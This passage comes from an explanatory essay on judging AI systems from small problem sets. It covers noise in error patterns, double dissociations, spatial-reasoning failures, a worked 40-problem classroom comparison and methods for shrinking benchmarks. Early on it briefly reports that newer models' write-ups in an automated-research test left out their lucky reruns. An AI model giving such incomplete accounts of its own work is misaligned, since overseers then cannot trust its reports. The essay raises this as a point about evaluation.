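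The second reason covers only correct answers, but a study of errors needs explanations of wrong ones. A tester can check such an explanation by repeating the calculation the system describes. If the calculation gives the same wrong number, the explanation is probably genuine.

Newer models' accounts of their work can also be incomplete. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, for example, the write-ups contained little or nothing about the models' lucky reruns. Records of tool calls and program runs are therefore better evidence of what a model did than its own summary.

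### Is a crossover evidence of different strengths?

Davis and Aaronson had the impression that the two plug-ins were "incomparable in power", because each could solve problems the other could not. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about a similar inference.

Suppose a patient with damage to the temporal lobes has trouble telling objects apart by sight but not by touch. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or sight may just be easier to disrupt. The second explanation would be less likely if another patient, with damage elsewhere in the brain, had trouble with touch but not with sight. According to Davies (2010), *Double Dissociation*, Hans-Lukas Teuber named this combination a *double dissociation* in 1955 and said it was needed for "conclusive proof".

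*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of what the pattern rules out. Assume that performance on both tasks depends on one process, and that more of the process never makes either performance worse. If the first patient does better than the second with touch, the first must have more of the process. If the second does better with sight, the second must have more, which is a contradiction. In the same way, if every success rate rose with a single general capability, the more capable of two AI systems could never be worse at any kind of problem. A crossover in their true success rates would refute that assumption. But the proof applies to true performance, and a tester sees only noisy scores.

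Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, showed how noise can produce the pattern. They trained a small neural network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged versions of it, each missing a random 3% of its connections. Some versions kept most of their irregular nouns but lost many regular verbs, and others did the reverse. All the versions came from one network with one mechanism and had equally severe damage. Juola and Plunkett consider the extreme cases the expected tails of a bell curve. They add that doctors write up the unusual patients, so the published cases come mostly from those tails.

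Their own experiment also has a small-sample problem. The undamaged network got only 20 of its 26 irregular nouns right, so one word changed a damaged version's score by 5% of that network's score.

Other critics doubt that even a real double dissociation reveals separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports that when a simple electrical system was systematically damaged, double dissociations typically would not reveal its modules. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. The two systems of 2023 had a similar overlap, since both were GPT-4 and only the plug-in differed.

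Davies replies that neuropsychologists don't need the inference to be logically certain. Like other scientists, they look for the best explanation, so a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms if those explain it better than the alternatives do. This seems right, and for AI systems the first alternative to rule out is chance. Anyone can test for chance by running the systems again to see whether the same errors return, whereas neuropsychologists can't repeat a patient's injury to see whether it causes the same deficit.

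### Two copies of one system also cross over

Suppose two copies of the same system each have an even chance of solving each of ten borderline problems. On each problem, there is a 1/4 chance that only the first copy succeeds and a 1/4 chance that only the second does, so they differ on five problems on average. The chance that each copy solves at least one problem that the other fails is 1 − 2(3/4)¹⁰ + (1/2)¹⁰, or about 89%. A tester who ran each copy once would usually conclude that each could do things the other couldn't.

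Repeated runs help distinguish real differences from chance. If two copies of the same system each solve a borderline problem half the time, a difference between them has only a 25% chance of recurring in the same direction when both try again. If one system solves the problem 90% of the time and the other 10%, the chance that only the stronger one solves it on a rerun is 81%. With five attempts each, the two copies have only a 1 in 512 chance that one solves the borderline problem every time and the other never does. A crossover, where each system solves some problems that the other fails, should count only if the differences in both directions persist across reruns like these.

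Davis and Aaronson ran most problems once. Counting only full credit and leaving out the sorting problems, Code Interpreter solved 15 problems that Wolfram Alpha didn't, and Wolfram Alpha solved 11 that Code Interpreter didn't. Two copies of one system would also differ on 26 problems, on average, if 52 of these 98 problems were borderline, with a 50% chance of being solved on each run, and the results on the rest never varied. That is a lot of borderline problems, so some of the differences are probably real, but the scores can't show which.

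The outputs can help show which error patterns are worth believing. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter tried to use random simulation to estimate a probability of about 10⁻²¹, the one Wolfram Alpha couldn't simplify. The simulation would need about 10²¹ trials to produce a single success. The same failure would recur whenever GPT-4 chose simulation to estimate a tiny probability.

One system can be more capable overall even if another is truly better on a few problems. In 2024, o1-preview solved 90 of the 105 problems, far more than either earlier system, but failed two that both of them had answered correctly. One of the two was the Walden Pond problem, which the earlier systems had got right for the wrong reasons.

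### Seven to three on the clockwise cities

The largest gap in any problem family was on the clockwise order of cities, where Code Interpreter got nine of 12 right and Wolfram Alpha got five. That gap is too small to show that Code Interpreter made GPT-4 better at geography. Both were right on two problems, Code Interpreter alone on seven and Wolfram Alpha alone on three. The exact p-value for a split of seven to three is 352/1,024, or 0.34.

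The records are even stronger evidence against the conclusion. GPT-4 never called Code Interpreter on these problems, so running programs can't explain its nine correct answers. It called Code Interpreter on only three of the 53 Calculation-Free problems. The other system called Wolfram Alpha for all 12 routes and still did worse than guessing. Neither system explained its answers.

Because each question has only two possible answers, the scores also reveal what each system said:

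| | Right on the 6 clockwise routes | Right on the 6 counterclockwise routes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | 5 | 4 |

Wolfram Alpha's system answered "counterclockwise" nine times out of 12. On a set of only counterclockwise routes, the two systems would have tied. As with the prime numbers, a preference for one answer may have affected the results more than knowledge did. The wording may have encouraged that preference, because Davis and Aaronson print the first question with the choice "counterclockwise or counterclockwise order". But this could be a misprint in the paper only, and Code Interpreter's system, which presumably got the same question, answered "clockwise" seven times.

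The preference may also be chance. Twelve coin flips would split nine to three or wider about 15% of the time. The two systems also disagreed on ten of the 12 routes, which two independent guessers would do only 2% of the time. But nobody predicted that pattern, and a reader who checks 50 possible patterns should expect to find one this rare by chance.

### Did the weakness on spatial problems last?

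Davis had already named spatial reasoning as a weak point when he gave the same problems to o1-preview in 2024, so the retest could have contradicted him. The model made 15 errors: eight on the Arbitrary Numerical problems, five on the Calculation-Free ones and two on the Motivated Numerical ones. He also described a wrong sign in the pendulum problem and an answer off by one year in the compound-interest problem, but counted both as correct. Davis concluded that most of the errors were purely geometric or involved a failure of spatial reasoning in physics.

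About ten of the 15 fit that description. But most of the problems are spatial too. Counting the geometry problems and every Calculation-Free family except sorting gives this comparison:

| Kind of problem | Problems | o1-preview's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 62 | 10 | 16% |
| Other | 43 | 5 | 12% |

The difference is far too small to establish a special weakness. It is larger on the Arbitrary Numerical problems alone, where o1-preview failed five of 13 spatial problems and three of the other 19. But chance would produce a difference that large about a fifth of the time. These counts include all 12 clockwise problems as successes, although Davis ran only three.

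The content of the errors is better evidence than their number. In the eclipse problems, the observer is either on the near side of the moon, which faces the earth, or on the far side. O1-preview got all four near-side problems right and then gave the same answers for the far side, as if the moon didn't block the view. That is one mistake repeated four times, so it shouldn't count as four pieces of evidence for a general weakness. But it is specific enough to predict which other problems the model would fail. O1-preview similarly ignored the earth's rotation on one satellite problem and a condition about where one corner had to be on the cube problem.

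Larger tests from 2026, using problems that Davis didn't write, have found spatial weaknesses in newer models. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 61% on SpatialGen-Bench, a test that uses images, when it answered in text. People scored 88%. According to the study, the main difficulty is keeping track of spatial relations and carrying them over to another viewpoint. The eclipse problems also require a change of viewpoint, from the earth to the moon.

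*Spatial-IQ* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and three open-weight models. On multiple-choice questions, the models tended to choose particular wrong answers, while people showed no significant preference. Consistent errors suggest a shared cause more strongly than scattered ones do. The models' results varied a lot between subtasks, so the study doesn't conclude that they lack spatial ability altogether.

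Failures on tests with images could come from poor vision instead of poor spatial reasoning. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026), people solved 98% of spatial puzzles written entirely as text, while the best of seven models, Qwen 3.5 397B, solved 38%. Four of the models solved fewer than 10%. None of the seven was among the strongest models of the time, though. Qwen's score also rose to 48% with a marked-up picture, so the format explains part of the gap.

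Another possible confusion, similar to the interface failures of 2023, arises when a model draws a layout by writing a program. If the layout is bad, the model may have arranged the objects badly or just programmed badly. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) separates these two causes by also giving the model a finished description to turn into code. A model that can do this but still produces poor layouts of its own probably has trouble with the arrangement.

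The spatial pattern therefore has much better support now than Davis and Aaronson's problems alone could give it. But newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested in these studies, and the results don't show whether the weakness remains.

### An impression that failed a count

In the summer of 2026, AI seemed to be especially good at disproving mathematical conjectures. After the unit distance conjecture was disproved in May, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* describes announcements on 23 and 30 July that two more conjectures were false, one of them 153 years old. The title of Xena (2026), *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, expresses the same impression. The pattern is plausible, because a counterexample is often easier to check than a long proof and a computer can search through many candidates.

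djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested the idea by counting. Among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the results by AI. That figure means little on its own, just as ten spatial errors out of 15 mean little without the number of spatial problems. Counterexamples made up about a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's share was slightly lower, not higher.

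*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share of counterexamples, 78 of 372 (21%), in a large set of results that OpenAI released in October. The two counts probably share some results, so they are not independent, but both contradict the claim that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

These results don't show that AI is equally good at proving and disproving. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues, so it produced results on about 9% of them. To compare its success rates on true and false conjectures, we would need to know how many of the unsolved ones are false, which nobody knows. The impression may also have been accurate in July but become outdated as the systems improved.

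### Four criteria

A pattern in the errors is more believable if someone predicted it before seeing the answers. If a reader checks 20 possible patterns, each with a 5% chance of appearing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear. The pattern also needs to appear across several dissimilar problems, because a system can fail four versions of one eclipse question for the same reason. The outputs should show a mechanism that could produce the errors, and the pattern should recur on new problems, preferably written by someone else.

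| Pattern | Predicted? | Unlike instances? | Visible mechanism? | Found on new problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures at the tool interface | No | Yes | Yes, in the recorded calls | Yes, in SciBench |
| Weakness on spatial problems | By 2024 | Yes | Partly, in the eclipse answers | Yes, with newer models |
| Each plug-in solves what the other can't | No | Yes | In a few cases | Not tested |
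| Code Interpreter is better at clockwise order | No | No, one family in one chat | No, GPT-4 never called it | Not tested |
| AI mainly finds counterexamples | No | Yes | Plausible, but not shown | No, two counts contradict it |

An error pattern should be believed most when it recurs on new problems, since neither hindsight nor one author's taste can easily explain that. If the errors seem to share a cause, that cause suggests which new problems to try. For example, if o1-preview failed the far-side eclipse problems because it ignored what blocks the view, it should also fail when a hill stands between an observer and the sunset. If it passed, the weakness would be narrower than the eclipse answers suggest.

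## How can a small comparison be made to show more?

A tester with time for only about 40 problems can avoid many of the faults of hand-picked sets by planning the comparison before running it. Suppose a physics instructor wants to recommend one of two AI systems, A and B, to students who check their homework with AI. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

### From a claim to 40 problems

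The instructor first writes down the claim she is testing: "A, with its Python tool, solves more of our first-year mechanics exercises than B does with its own." This fixes the systems and the target population, so she can't change either to suit the results. She also decides that a difference of less than 15 points wouldn't affect her recommendation. If a 5-point difference mattered to her, she would need far more than 40 problems to have enough power to detect it.

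Her course has 60 topics with about equal numbers of exercises. She draws 20 of them at random, so that her favorites aren't over-represented, and asks four colleagues to write the problems for five topics each, so that the result depends less on one person's habits. Spreading the problems over many topics also reduces the design effect. In Qiu's data on software problems, 40 tasks spread evenly over eight projects gave a slightly steadier score than 40 tasks drawn at random. But the even spread made small projects count as much as large ones, which shifted the average score by 3 to 4 points. If some of the instructor's topics had many more exercises than others, she would have to weight the topics by their number of exercises.

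Her colleagues write all the problems and answers before anyone runs either system. Otherwise they might keep a problem because one of the systems failed it.

Each topic gets two problems, an original and a variant that changes one feature. For example, the original might ask how long a 1 kg block takes to slide 2 meters down a frictionless 30-degree ramp, which is 0.90 seconds. A variant with a 3 kg block has the same answer, but if the variant replaces the block with a solid ball that rolls without slipping, the answer rises to 1.07 seconds, because some of the energy goes into making the ball spin. A system that applies the sliding formula to anything on a ramp will solve the original and fail the rolling version. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing language models with groups of such near-copies. The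 instructor's colleagues write ten variants that should change the answer and ten that shouldn't, so a system can't do well by always changing its answer or never changing it.

Twenty problems with one variant each give a less precise overall comparison than 40 unrelated problems. If results on the two problems in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 problems carry as much information as about 27 unrelated ones. A tester who only wants to know which system scores higher would do better to write one problem for each of 40 topics.

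### Running the systems and grading the answers

Each system attempts every problem five times, each time in a new chat, with the tools and time limit that students would have. Suppose variation between attempts contributes 0.2 to the variance of the paired difference, and variation between problems contributes 0.1. With 40 unrelated problems, averaging over five attempts then reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 24 percentage points to 17.

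The two systems produce 400 answers in total. A colleague removes the systems' names and shuffles the answers, and the instructor grades them using partial-credit rules she wrote beforehand. If she knew which system wrote each answer, she might read ambiguous answers from her favorite more generously.

She could also have a language model grade the answers, but Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on such grades without correcting them. Even a judge that usually agrees with people can slightly favor one system, for instance by giving longer answers higher grades. For many numerical measures of agreement, Arawjo found that false alarms were most common when the agreement between judge and people was "almost perfect". The correction requires people to grade a random sample of the answers too. In the simplest version, she would subtract the judge's average grade on that sample from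 the human average, then add the difference to the judge's average for all the answers. Arawjo's program requires at least 15 human grades.

### What the instructor can report

A succeeds in 142 of its 200 attempts (71%) and B in 114 (57%). With two problems per topic and five attempts at each, each system has ten attempts per topic. The gaps are:

| A's successes minus B's | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
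|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The instructor treats each topic as one data point because the ten attempts at a topic aren't independent. The gaps average 14 percentage points with a standard deviation of 26, so the standard error is 26/√20, or 5.8 points. With only 20 data points, the 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from 2 to 26 points. Treating all 400 attempts as independent would have given a narrower interval, from 5 to 23 points, that overstated the evidence.

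The three topics with the largest gaps are all about rotation, and they account for 18 of A's 28 extra successes. On the other 17 topics, A leads by only 6 points, with an interval from −4 to 16. In the variants, B often gives a rolling object the answer that would be correct for a sliding one, and A seldom does, which may explain the gap on rotation.

But the instructor noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. So she asks a colleague who hasn't seen them to write ten new problems about rolling and spinning objects, and runs each system once on each problem. B makes the same mistake on seven of them, and A makes it on one of those seven. That leaves six problems on which only B makes the mistake and none on which only A does, which gives an exact p-value of 0.031.

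She could report the result this way: "A is probably better than B at exercises for this course, by 2 to 26 points. Much of its lead comes from rotation, where B tends to treat rolling objects as sliding. On the other topics, we can't tell which system is better." The result doesn't show whether the gap exceeds her 15-point threshold, or which system is better at electricity or more capable in general. An instructor whose course leaves out rotation would have little reason to prefer A.

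Finally, she publishes every problem, answer key and output, including the failed attempts, so that others can check the grading and try other analyses. Wang likewise asks the people who run leaderboards to release results for each question, ideally from several attempts. Once the problems are public, a test of next year's systems will need new ones.

### How 100 questions can stand in for 14,000

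Another way to improve a small set is to choose it systematically from a large benchmark. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' MMLU scores from 100 of them, with an average error of about 2 points. For a model that solves 60% of the questions, a random sample of 100 would be off by about 4 points on average, so it would take nearly 400 random questions to match the accuracy of the chosen 100.

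The method requires earlier models' results on every question. Maia Polo and colleagues collected results for 395 models from a public leaderboard, used three quarters of the models to choose the questions, and tested the method on the rest. In the simpler version, a program groups questions that the same models tended to get right. It then picks the most typical question in each group as an *anchor item* and gives it a weight equal to the group's share of the benchmark. If a group contains 3% of the questions, a new model that solves the group's anchor item gets 3 points, as if it had solved the whole group.

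The better version uses *item response theory*, which test designers developed for exams such as the SAT. It assumes a logistic curve like the one behind Epoch AI's capability index, but with several abilities instead of one, so that a model solves a question with probability

1/(1 + e^−(*α*·*θ* − *β*))

Here *θ* is a list of the model's abilities, *α* is how much the question depends on each of them, and *β* is how hard the question is. The program estimates *α* and *β* for every question from the earlier models' results and then groups questions with similar values to choose the anchors.

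When a new model answers the 100 anchors, the program estimates the model's abilities and predicts how it would do on the other 13,900 questions. The final estimate is a weighted average of this prediction and the anchor score. The anchor score gets more weight when there are more anchors, because adding anchors reduces its chance error but doesn't correct any error in the theory's assumptions.

The instructor couldn't use this method on her new problems, because no earlier models have answered them. Even a perfect estimate of a system's MMLU score would show only how well it does on MMLU.

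### Does it work for new systems?

Both versions assume that new models succeed and fail in patterns like those of earlier ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this assumption on 40 models specialized in areas such as programming, biology and finance. The simple version became less accurate, while the version based on item response theory was only slightly affected. The researchers expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions but solves hard ones, or for one far more capable than its predecessors, and recommend updating the anchors regularly.

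*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than taking a random sample of questions and using a regression on earlier models' results to predict the rest. All became much less accurate for models stronger than those they had learned from, and few then beat the plain average of a random sample. This is a serious limitation because people most want to compare the newest systems.

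Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *BayesAME*. They also tested models outside the range of earlier ones, but found that choosing questions helped and that several methods reliably beat the random average. Their own method adds one question at a time and stops when the estimate is steady and its uncertainty is small enough. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues also devised a method that consistently, if modestly, beat the random average for stronger models. Cordero Encinar's method also goes back to random choice when many questions have identical past results.

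Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, got good predictions from as few as 30 earlier models. Their method tends to select questions of medium difficulty that don't duplicate each other. They advise against using it for models much better or worse than those 30, since such a model might solve or fail every chosen question.

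Ranking two models is also different from estimating one model's score. A subset that overrates both models by 5 points still ranks them correctly. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore measured how far apart two models must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, the gap had to be 12.5 points for the tinyBenchmarks method and 20 for random selection. On the harder MMLU-Pro, no method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart with ten questions. With around 250 questions, random selection did about as well as the other methods.

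Even these figures are optimistic for anyone who wants a statistically significant result. A subset will rank two models correctly 80% of the time if the true gap between them is 0.84 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant difference, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 11 times as many questions for the same gap in scores.

Wang also objects that when run-to-run noise is high, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, however well someone chose them. Suppose the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over 100 equally weighted anchors is 0.1. Run-to-run noise alone gives the score a standard error of √(0.1/100), or 3.2 points, compared with less than 0.3 points on all 14,000 questions. The same noise in earlier models' results can make two questions look alike by chance. Ten attempts at each anchor would reduce the standard error to 1 point but require 1,000 answers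 instead of 100. Where a model's internal probabilities are available, its probability of giving the right answer can replace the right-or-wrong score. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that this made estimates much more accurate.

A simpler solution is to use more questions. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, estimated seven models' scores from 1,500 randomly drawn MMLU questions with an average error of 0.44 points, a twelfth of the error they measured for tinyBenchmarks. But they used 15 times as many questions as tinyBenchmarks, and their draw was lucky, since other random sets of that size had an average error of 0.85 points.

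### What large benchmarks get right and wrong

With thousands of questions, chance matters much less, but the questions may still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how well a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* points out that a benchmark built from such an exam wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

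For that review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so builders of large benchmarks often neglect chance too. The reviewers recommend random or stratified sampling and note that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a larger one.

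A large benchmark doesn't settle every ranking either. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro was too small to resolve four of nine pairs of neighboring models. One pair was only 0.08 points apart, and reliably detecting a gap that small would take more than ten million questions. Another pair, the fourth and fifth models, was 6.6 points apart, which would normally take only 432 questions to detect. But the lead came mostly from a few subjects, and once Kotawala allowed for this, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark's 12,032.

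A gap between two models can be statistically significant even when the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. On one benchmark of 10,042 questions, two models scored 0.46 points apart, and the usual test gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the 0.05 threshold. The exact test gave 0.054, and the benchmark had only about half the questions needed for 80% power.

Large benchmarks are still far more precise than a few dozen problems. Kotawala also made 40 comparisons between five smaller models on four benchmarks with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 questions. The benchmarks could distinguish the models in all 23 comparisons with gaps above 5 points, but in none of the seven with gaps of 2 points or less. The instructor's 40 problems couldn't reliably detect even a 10-point gap. If a large benchmark's questions resemble her course's exercises, its results should count for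 more than her own overall score.

### Reading 40 answers or scoring thousands

Because her test is small, she can read the answers. An automatic grader would have recorded B's failures on rotation without showing that B was treating rolling objects as sliding. Reading can also reveal faults in the test itself, such as wrong answer keys or the formatting marks that made GPT-4's programs fail in 2023.

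However, someone who reads only 40 answers will miss most rare problems. If a system invents a physical constant in 1% of its answers, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the 40 will contain an example. A set of 4,000 answers would contain about 40 examples, but an automatic grader might simply mark them wrong, or even right if the final number was close enough.

A tester with access to a large benchmark's outputs can read 40 answers chosen at random, describe any fault precisely enough for a program or a second reader to recognize it, and then count how often it occurs in the rest. If she reads only wrong answers, she will learn about the causes of failure but miss correct answers that the system reached by a faulty method.
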